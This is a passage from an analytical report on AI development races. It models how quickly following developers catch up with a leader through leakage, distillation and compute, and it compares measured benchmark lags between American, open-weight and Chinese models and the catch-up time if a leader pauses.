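The effect of cutting the transfer from the leader to the follower depends on each bloc's own feedback strength. At 0.8, cutting it ends the explosion, and the gap still closes, but more slowly. At 1.1, the explosion continues and the gap starts to widen. So secrecy helps produce a single winner only if the leader's research is explosive on its own.

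Burtsev simulates three networks, measuring the time until any actor reaches human-level AI and then superintelligence.

| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition between blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

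In the closed network, the leading laboratory starts at the threshold of 1 and gradually pulls away from the others. In the open network, no actor reaches the threshold alone, yet the last stage takes less than half as long. The open network also has less research effort and a longer delay, so its faster progress must come from sharing. In the third network, transfer between the leading blocs raises the joint number to about 1.15, although each bloc is below 1. Burtsev chose these values for illustration. Nobody has measured how strongly one developer's advances raise another's research productivity, so the simulations show only that sharing could matter this much.

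*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models how people break records in open and closed competitions. In the model, when competitors withhold their solutions, those with access to the frontier keep setting records while everyone else's chances of setting one fall steeply, so the gap between them widens. Disclosure can also speed up progress at the frontier itself.

A leader that cuts leakage may therefore also slow its own growth, and the break-even condition can account for this. Suppose p − d is 0.1, the leader's growth rate is 0.5 a month and leakage is 6 percent a month. Self-reinforcement is then 5 percent a month, so the log gap closes by 1 percent a month. If the leader halves leakage and keeps its growth rate, the gap widens by 2 percent a month. But if isolation also halves its growth rate, self-reinforcement drops to 2.5 percent and the gap still closes, by 0.5 percent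 a month.

The loss would be smaller if the leader could keep using its rivals' discoveries while hiding its own. That requires the rivals to continue publishing, and they may stop once the leader stops.

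## How fast followers have caught up so far

A leader with strong feedback pulls away only if leakage to the follower is slow enough. The time lag between the leader's models and the follower's is the closest thing to a measurement of leakage. In the first half of 2026, the big American companies were mostly within four months of one another on public tests. The best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were about four to eight months behind the best closed American models, as were the best Chinese models, which were often the same ones.

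### Rival frontier companies

Epoch AI publishes the scores behind its Capabilities Index, so readers can match many new models with an earlier rival that scored about the same. The table is an original calculation from the scores as of late May 2026.

| Follower's model | Score | Earlier rival and its score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) | 147.4 | OpenAI's o3, 147.3 | 2.8 months |
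| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 149.9 | OpenAI's GPT-5, 150.0 | 3.6 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.7 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 0.8 months |
| Meta's Muse Spark (April 2026) | 155.1 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 155.3 | 2.0 months |

The lead also changed hands. Gemini 3 Pro put Google ahead in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it 23 days later. Gemini 3.1 Pro regained first place for Google in February 2026, but GPT-5.4 Pro took it back within two weeks. Most of these differences were about a point or less, well within the uncertainty of the scores, so it is doubtful which company was really ahead at any given time. The real companies were mostly closer together than those in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's rivals start three to nine months behind.

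### Open-weight and Chinese models

Three organisations regularly estimate these lags in months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its results for models that anyone can download. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability and gave its first public estimate of the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

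| Evaluator | Date | Follower | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models | General index | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models | General index | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
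| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The lag was always between four and 14 months.

The results don't show a clear trend. The gap in hacking has narrowed, with AISI measuring a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch AI's figure for the general lag of open-weight models grew slightly, from three months to four.

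Estimates of the lag differ, at four months and eight, partly because evaluators measure it differently. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. This method favors the follower, which counts as level if it beats the older model in just 5 percent of recalculations from resampled scores. If the follower had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months.

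Epoch AI also counts a follower's lag from when the frontier moves past the follower's level, rather than from when the frontier first reaches that level. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Its lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months if counted from GPT-5.

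CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. That lag corresponds to the longer count. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solve which tasks. On its scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model matched American models that were only two months old.

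### One model with several lags

The measured lag of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, depends heavily on the choice of test. Each lag in the table starts at the release of the American model that GLM-5.2 matched. The third row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), and the CAISI rows come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026).

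| Test | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

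The lag is shortest when measured by the developer's own results and longest when measured on a long task, a simulated attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulation as weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks because it has few such simulations, and it cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. If the second explanation is right, the longer lag is probably more relevant to AI research, which also consists of long tasks.

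CAISI's results on individual tests show where the gap is. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a mathematics test and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1, but both scores are so close to the maximum that neither model could lead by much. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

Evaluations of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 diverged even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the newest American models, at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

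Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Those models also gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The assessment doesn't estimate how many months behind Kimi K3 is.

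### Percentages and months

News reports often express the gap between countries as a percentage. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead of China's best in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported larger gaps from Bloomberg Intelligence, with 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of about 3 percent in October and also called it the lowest on record.

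Such percentages depend on where the scale starts. The average 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index is about 5 percent of the leader's score. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 14 percent.

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so an 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress. At 6 points a year, Epoch's figure for models without reasoning, it would equal 16 months. If each doubling of software adds 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, 8 points correspond to a 3.4-fold gap in software between developers with equal compute.

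A score gap can therefore grow while the time lag stays the same. A follower that is always four months behind trails by 2 points when the frontier gains 6 points a year, and by almost 5 when it gains 14. The *AI Index* also reports that closed models' lead over open ones rose from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent, and this effect may explain part of that rise.

### Comparing companies by training loss

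Pretraining loss could in principle provide a common scale for comparing developers. Pachocki proposed using it this way and published OpenAI's figures, even though doing so helps competitors see more clearly where the company stands. Kaplan responded two weeks later by publishing Anthropic's curve.

The two curves do not show which company is ahead. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's observation that each company measures loss on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so a company with a worse model could still have a lower loss. If both companies tested their models on the same unseen text and reported loss in the same units, the gap between the dates when they reached a given loss would measure the lead in pretraining. Kaplan raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies,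 and those evaluators could run this test. It would still not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

### Unreleased and distilled models

Most of these lags compare released models, and a leader's internal models can be well ahead of those. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Grok 4 came out 2.8 months after the release and 6.6 months after the announcement. Epoch AI warns that leading companies do not always release their best models, which makes its estimate of the lag too low. OpenAI's loss data include one internal model, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham leave out of their trend line.

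Followers may also delay releasing their models, so the error in the measured lag depends on the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's. If the leader waits four months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, the measured lag is three months too short.

Distillation can make a follower look closer than it is, because a model may learn to pass a test without learning everything its teacher can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for small models that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 model. A version with 7 billion parameters nearly matched R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, scoring 92.8 percent against 97.3, but fell well short on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, scoring 49.1 percent against 71.5.

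The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at difficult hacking tasks. Distillation would fit the pattern, but so would tuning to public benchmarks. For a contest in automated research, the relevant lag is in how much each developer's AI speeds up that developer's research, which none of these tests measures directly.

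### Why a steady lag does not reveal the leakage rate

Even a perfectly measured lag would not show how much of the follower's progress came from the leader. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the fairly steady lag of Chinese developers to a gap in compute that has not changed much. Leakage could also keep the lag steady by making up for the follower's smaller resources.

The following calculation is original. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Suppose both developers' inputs grow at this rate, and the follower always has half the leader's inputs, including compute. The follower then has the inputs today that the leader had 7.6 months ago. If it is just as good at research, its models will always be 7.6 months behind, even without leakage. A follower with a tenth of the leader's inputs would be 25 months behind, so if it is only seven months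 behind, something else must be helping it.

The amount of leakage needed follows from the growth equation. Let s be the follower's own pace of research as a share of the leader's pace when the leader was at the same level. For a small gap, the time lead changes each month by:

1 − s − δ × time lead

The leader moves one month ahead, and the follower recovers s months through its own work and the rest by learning from the leader. The lead is steady when these cancel out, so that:

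δ = (1 − s) / time lead

The pace s depends on the follower's inputs and the parallelization exponent p. The table shows the leakage rate that would keep the lag at seven months.

| Follower's inputs compared with the leader's | Lag without leakage | Monthly leakage needed if p = 0.3 | Monthly leakage needed if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 7.6 months | 0.2 percent | 0.4 percent |
| One-quarter | 15 months | 2.9 percent | 5.2 percent |
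| One-tenth | 25 months | 5.6 percent | 9.0 percent |

In the standard example, where p is 0.6, the break-even leakage rate starts at about 3.5 percent a month. The same seven-month lag could occur with leakage far below that rate, which would let the leader pull away, or far above it.

Some developers probably belong near the bottom row. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about one-eleventh of the training compute, though the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If software efficiency triples each year, ordinary progress over those months would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7.

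Distillation might account for much of the remainder. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can make training several times more efficient, but doubts that it fully offsets a tenfold shortage of compute. Moonshot's own discoveries, or benchmarks that overstate its models' abilities, could also explain part of the difference. If the true lag of a follower with a tenth of the inputs is 12 months, rather than the seven that benchmarks suggest, the leakage needed at p = 0.6 falls from 9.0 to 4.3 percent.

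The formula could also understate leakage. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months for a training run. A steady four-month lag might therefore mean that ideas spread almost at once and that most of the delay is training time. In that case, the lag would not fall below about three months, however fast ideas leaked.

Individual cases can isolate the effect of copying better than averages can. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. These cases show that important advances can spread quickly, but they are cases where copying worked, and DeepMind and OpenAI had already shown that the goal was achievable.

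A better test would be an event that changed leakage but not the follower's resources, such as a leader withdrawing its models from sale. If the follower then fell behind faster, the change would indicate how much it had been learning from those models. Evaluators would need access to the withdrawn models to measure the change.

### Anthropic's claim of a 12- to 24-month lead

In May 2026 Anthropic claimed that closing loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Both measures would also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in the claim.

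The size of the claimed lead is plausible under the calculation above. If nothing leaked, a follower with a third of the leader's inputs would end up 12 months behind, and one with a ninth would be 24 months behind. But distillation is only one kind of leakage. If people continued to change jobs and publish papers, a follower would fall that far behind only if it had even fewer inputs.

Epoch AI's April analysis partly supports the claim. Epoch thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. It also quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu, who thought the gap might be widening. But Epoch noted that Chinese companies could get more compute by smuggling chips and renting cloud computing, and it was much less certain about the longer run.

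Timing is a further problem, because a time lead can grow by at most one month per month. A seven-month lead would take 17 months to reach 24 months even if Chinese progress stopped completely, and 34 months if Chinese developers kept moving at half the American pace. Thirty-four months from May 2026 is March 2029, well after mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median date that spring for fully automated coding.

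## Catch-up time when the leader slows or stops

Catch-up time is the number of months a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped work today. It can differ a lot from the leader's time lead. A follower seven months behind would catch up in seven months if it were retracing the leader's path with the same fixed amount of compute. But a follower that owes much of its speed to the leader's advances would slow down once the leader stopped producing them. Catch-up time limits how long a leader can pause to make its systems safe, or to turn its advantage into power, before it loses first place.

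Gan models the relationship between the two quantities to find out how long countries could keep up an agreement like the one in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040.

### The follower's two sources of progress

Gan measures capability on an index that starts at 0 with the Automated Coder and reaches 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The gap, G, is the difference between the two developers' positions on this index, and the follower moves up it at this rate:

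follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the rate of leakage, which Gan calls "diffusion". In the full model, a rises as the follower's compute grows and its AI improves. Holding it constant gives a simpler version with an exact solution.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. Each month, the follower's own research then removes a fixed amount of the gap, and leakage removes a fixed share of whatever is left. After t months the gap is:

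G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G₀ / a

The ratio u is leakage divided by the follower's own research when the leader halts. If u is 4, the follower was getting four-fifths of its progress from the leader.

To compare T* with the time lead, Gan supposes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Its speed was then a + δG₀, the time lead was G₀/(a + δG₀), and:

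catch-up time / time lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With no leakage the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead takes six months to erase. The ratio rises with u, because a follower that depends heavily on the leader loses most of its speed as the gap closes.

### A six-month lead and a year to catch up

Gan's main example has a time lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Both figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for slowing American AI development. The ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9, so the follower gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader. The leakage rate in this simple version is 13.3 percent a month.

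The table shows the gap after the halt, calculated for this report from Gan's formula. The gap is in months of progress at the speed both developers had before the halt.

| Months since the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed compared with before | Share of its progress from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 months | 100 percent | 80 percent |
| 3 | 3.5 months | 67 percent | 70 percent |
| 6 | 1.9 months | 45 percent | 55 percent |
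| 9 | 0.7 months | 30 percent | 33 percent |
| 12 | none | 20 percent | none |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. In Gan's full calibration, where the follower's own research accelerates, leakage accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

The extra six months depend on the assumption that leakage slows as the gap narrows. If every discovery instead reached the follower after a fixed six-month delay, the follower would have everything the leader knew within six months of the halt, and the catch-up time could not exceed the time lead. The rapid reproductions of AlphaFold 2 and OpenAI's o1 look more like a fixed delay. Distillation fits Gan's equation better if the last part of a gap is the hardest to copy, as DeepSeek's small distilled models suggest.

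### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed v, the gap changes each month by v − a − δG. It therefore settles at a resting gap, where the leader's progress exactly offsets the follower's:

resting gap = (v − a) / δ

The follower overtakes only if the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research, which makes the resting gap negative. In the example, the follower's own research runs at about 20 percent of the original speed. A leader that cut its speed to 10 percent would lose its lead after about 16 months, compared with 12 if it stopped completely. A leader that cut its speed to 50 percent would stay ahead indefinitely, but the gap would shrink from six months of progress towards 2.2, and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months towards 6.8. (These are original calculations with constant speeds.)

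At the resting gap, both developers move at the same speed, so a leader that halves its speed eventually halves the follower's too. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo similarly argues that slowing the United States would also slow China, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. The equation limits this effect, because the follower can still advance at the speed of its own research however slowly the leader moves.

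In Gan's full model, the leader devotes half of its compute to capability research at full speed, but it could cut that share to about 0.86 percent and never fall behind. The follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, the leader can match the follower's own research with a small fraction of its usual research compute.

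A leader near that threshold keeps its lead but has almost no time to respond to anything unexpected. With 5 percent of compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety, the catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months. Even in a race at full speed, it dips from 12 months to 9.9 months.

The timing of the slowdown also matters. Gan tests a rule that bars a developer from using its newest models for research, and another that slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. Both rules slow development most late in the takeoff, when the most capable models would otherwise be speeding up research. The catch-up time falls to 3.9 months under the first rule and 1.5 months under the second, but the leader stays ahead in both cases.

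The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown could even enlarge the American lead at superhuman levels of capability if companies used the time to improve their security, which cannot yet keep out a determined state. Based on the resting gap in the constant-speed example, a leader that halved its speed would have to cut leakage by about 63 percent just to keep the gap the same.

### What lengthens the catch-up time

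Gan changes one feature of the follower at a time in the full model:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Leakage rate halved | 14.9 months |

The changes to research represent restrictions on chips, and the change to leakage represents better protection of algorithms. Halving the growth of research capacity has a small effect because the follower starts with the same capacity as before and only gradually falls below its old path.

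Leakage has the largest effect in the table partly because Gan cuts it by half but cuts the follower's own research speed by only a quarter. In the constant-speed formula, halving either one raises the catch-up time from 12 months to a little over 16. For small changes, Gan derives that a 1 percent cut in the follower's own research adds 1 percent of the time lead, while a 1 percent cut in leakage adds 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the time lead. In the main example both amounts are 1 percent of six months, so a 10 percent cut to either adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time were nine months with the same six-month lead, a cut to the follower's own research would add twice as much time as an equal percentage cut to leakage.

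Gan also considers a follower that is six months behind but less dependent on the leader. In every row of the next table except the last, the follower's own research makes up for the lost leakage, so it moves at the same speed when the leader halts.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from the leader | Its own research compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 13 percent | 12.0 months |
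| 61 percent | 27 percent | 9.1 months |
| 41 percent | 42 percent | 7.6 months |
| None | 71 percent | 6.0 months |
| None, with the leader's compute | 100 percent | 4.4 months |

Here less leakage goes with a shorter catch-up time, whereas in Gan's policy tests it produced a longer one. In those tests, a government blocks leakage without changing the follower's own research, so the follower slows down. Here, an observer knows only that the follower is six months behind and keeping pace, so evidence of little leakage implies that the follower's own research is strong, and that research does not weaken when the leader stops.

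The follower with equal compute needs less than six months to catch up because compute doubles every six months in the model. It repeats the leader's last six months of progress with about twice the compute the leader had at the time.

Compute growth during a pause also shortens the time the follower would need to catch up. If both countries pause and the follower secretly restarts after a year, it reaches the leader's level in 8.6 months. If it restarts after two years, it takes 5.7 months. The capability gap is the same in both cases, so it doesn't by itself determine how much time the leader has.

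### Where the six months and the year come from

The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. It gave no calculation for this estimate and said its proposals took less than a week to produce. The 18-month takeoff in Gan's model also comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and stressed that it was uncertain about takeoff speed.

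The time lead is better supported than the catch-up time because it roughly matches the lags evaluators have measured. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that China's top models were behind by "several months or more".

The implied share of leakage is sensitive to the 12-month catch-up time, which no American halt has tested. In the next table, the shares for 12 months are Gan's, and the other figures are original calculations from the constant-speed formula.

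| Time lead | Catch-up time | Share of the follower's progress from the leader | Monthly leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94 percent | 24 percent |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80 percent | 13 percent |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58 percent | 7 percent |
| 6 months | 9 months | 58 percent | 10 percent |
| 6 months | 7 months | 27 percent | 5 percent |

The 80 percent figure is therefore the AI Futures Project's judgment in another form, and citing it as evidence that China depends on American research would be circular. Kokotajlo's remark in the interview isn't independent support either, since he leads the project.

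An independent estimate of the share would help, but nobody seems to have a good one. *America First* (2026), a newsletter essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, asks what proportion of a foreign model's abilities derives from public American models, and lists this among the statistics that would be good to have. Its evidence is mostly social media posts, including one researcher's rough breakdown for Kimi K3. It also points out that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American laboratories now use.

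Some specialists think the share is lower than Gan's example implies. In Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (2026), Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, calls concerns about distillation largely overblown. An analyst at Silicon Data sees real algorithmic innovation in Kimi K3, and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv of New York University singles out its method for processing large amounts of data with less memory. These comments suggest that the follower's own research contributes more than a little to its progress, but they don't show how large the share is, because a laboratory can invent such methods and still learn a great deal from American models.

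Gan's calibration implies that the follower does as much research of its own as a developer with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. That looks low for the best Chinese developers, given that Kimi K2.5 used roughly one-eleventh of the estimated training compute of GPT-5. A follower that had a tenth of the leader's compute and used it equally well would do research at about 32 percent of the leader's pace. In Gan's comparison of more and less dependent followers, it would catch up in between 7.6 and 9.1 months. For a catch-up time of a year to be right, the follower would have to be much worse at turning compute into progress, or devote much less of its compute to research.

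Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) gives a longer estimate. It describes a Chinese plan to stay one to two years behind by smuggling chips and stealing American advances, rather than fall four to five years behind without them. Gan's follower would end up about three years behind if it had never learned anything from the leader (an original calculation), so in both accounts a follower this weak would be years behind on its own. But the four-to-five-year figure also assumes no smuggled chips, so it doesn't show the effect of leakage alone.

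Catch-up time also depends on which activities the leader halts. One option in the AI Futures Project's proposals is to make American companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Chinese developers could then keep distilling the existing models throughout the pause, as Gan's equation assumes. If the leader also withdrew its models from sale, leakage would fall and catching up would take longer. Theft of the leader's model weights would increase leakage and shorten the catch-up time.

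### Overtaking a paused leader and finishing second

In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps working. The follower passes it after 12 months, but the leader still reaches the end of the capability index first, in month 39.6.

Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own slow research. Meanwhile, the original leader's compute keeps doubling every six months. By month 36 it has 64 times as much as at the start, which makes its research eight times as fast at any given capability. It then makes progress in 3.6 months that would have taken it 18 months without the pause. The AI Futures Project warns of the same effect, comparing compute that accumulates during a pause to dry tinder.

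However, the follower stays in front for a long time. The figures here are original calculations from Gan's equations. When the leader restarts, the follower is at 0.21 on the index, the level the leader would have reached after ten months at full speed. The leader passes the follower in month 38, by which time the follower has had the most capable AI for about 26 months.

Whether those 26 months are decisive depends on what the follower can do with them. If a decisive lead means reaching the end of the index first, overtaking the paused leader is not enough. If the follower can use its temporary advantage to disable the leader's data centres or win a war, the leader may never restart. The leader can also end its pause early if it knows it has lost first place, so it can contest the follower's lead as long as it can detect that lead and respond.

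The leader's late victory also depends on how weak the follower is. Gan's calibrated follower would need until about month 48 to finish alone, so the leader could wait until month 46 and still win. A follower whose own research matched a tenth of the leader's compute would finish around month 35, just before the leader's planned restart. One with the leader's full compute would finish around month 20. The result also assumes that the leader's compute keeps growing at the same rate during the pause. If investors stopped paying for new chips because the leader was no longer developing better models, it would restart with less compute and might finish second.

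## The follower's share of compute

In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for three years still finishes first because its compute keeps growing during the pause. Compute also matters when nobody pauses, because a developer with automated research needs it to run both its AI researchers and the experiments they design. The follower's prospects depend on which of these limits research. The calculations below are original unless a source is named, and in most of them the follower has one-fifth of the leader's compute.

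### When AI labour sets the pace

The basic model assumes that more AI labour can make up for a lack of experiments. Suppose both stocks of chips are fixed and p is 0.6. At any given software level, the follower then works at 38 percent of the leader's speed (0.2^0.6), so it needs 2.6 times as long to get from one level to the next and falls further behind with every step. (At p = 0.3 the handicap is lighter, at 62 percent.)

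The table returns to the standard example, in which the follower automates its research six months after the leader.

| Returns to software research | Gap in month 20, equal compute | Gap in month 20, follower with one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 177-fold | about 17,500-fold |
| r = 1 | 8-fold | about 160-fold |
| r = 0.8 | 3.0-fold | 23-fold |

In every row of the last column, the time lead grows from six months to almost 15 by month 20. An r below 1 also no longer guarantees a shrinking gap. In the bottom row, where the follower has a fifth of the compute, the gap at r = 0.8 rises from 6-fold in month 6 to 23-fold in month 20, and it would approach 625-fold if nothing else intervened.

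### When experiments set the pace

Now suppose that AI labour is plentiful and only experimental compute, C, limits research:

growth rate of A = k × C^p × A^(−d)

Let both developers' compute grow at the same steady rate. As in the earlier estimate of the lag without leakage, the follower's inputs, and in the long run its software, then trail the leader's by a fixed time:

steady time lead = ln(compute ratio) / growth rate of compute

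If compute doubles every six months, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute is 2.3 doublings, or about 14 months, behind. The lag in months is the natural log of the ratio, 1.61, divided by the monthly growth rate, 0.116.

The formula for the time lead doesn't include r, the returns to software research. A higher r widens the gap in software, which settles at 5^r (3.6-fold at r = 0.8 and 6.9-fold at r = 1.2), but it also makes software grow faster, and the two effects cancel out in the time lead. If the developers have equal compute, the steady lead is zero, which is related to why Gan's follower caught up in 4.4 months instead of six when it had the leader's compute.

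The growth equation has a precedent in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which treats experimental compute as the only input to software research and finds that software growth settles at r times the growth of compute. The paper puts the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months. With p = 0.6 and compute doubling every six months, the half-life is about ten months. The follower's lag moves towards 14 months, whether it starts above or below that. A follower that starts six months behind would therefore be about ten months behind after a year and 12 after two, while one that starts 20 months behind would catch up slightly.

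The lag stays bounded only while compute keeps growing. If compute doubles once a year instead of twice, a fivefold ratio means a steady lag of 28 months. If growth stops, the follower again needs 2.6 times as long as the leader for each level, and its lag increases indefinitely. Whitfill and colleagues expect compute growth to slow, based on OpenAI's spending projections. In their forecast, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Such a slowdown delays both developers and lengthens the follower's lag.

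If r is below 1, growing compute can keep the lead bounded even when AI labour sets the pace. Software's feedback on itself fades, compute growth eventually determines the speed of both developers, and the lag again settles at 14 months. If r is above 1, the leader's software accelerates too soon for compute growth to help the follower keep up. In these models, the time lead can therefore grow without limit while compute is also growing only if r is above 1 and AI labour can replace experiments.

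### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how readily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more compute per unit of labour. The usual formula for research effort is:

effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

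Here γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can raise effort to any level on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and compute puts a ceiling on effort. The table gives the ceiling when both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible gain in effort from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
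| 0.7 | 5-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The 0.83 row matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. When σ is near 1, a small error in its value changes the ceiling enormously, so knowing that the inputs are complements is not enough to tell how soon compute would stop an acceleration.

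The formula also looks doubtful when applied to the past. With equal weights, it treats compute and labour symmetrically, so a fit made in 2012 would have implied that extra compute alone could raise research effort at most 32-fold. Experimental compute has since grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, far more than the research workforce. Either most of that growth was wasted, or a formula fitted to one period predicts poorly in a very different one.

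At σ = 1, labour can still raise effort without limit, but the smaller labour's weight, the less each doubling of it raises effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the weights from spending, because each input's weight equals its share of the budget if a lab divides its budget efficiently and markets are competitive. They guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending, so they give compute a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third. Doubling software then doubles AI labour but raises effort by only 26 percent, and the effective value of r falls to a third of what it was. All of their estimates of r are then below 1.

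The value of r at which progress accelerates on fixed compute therefore depends on σ:

| Relationship between AI labour and experimental compute | Requirement for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
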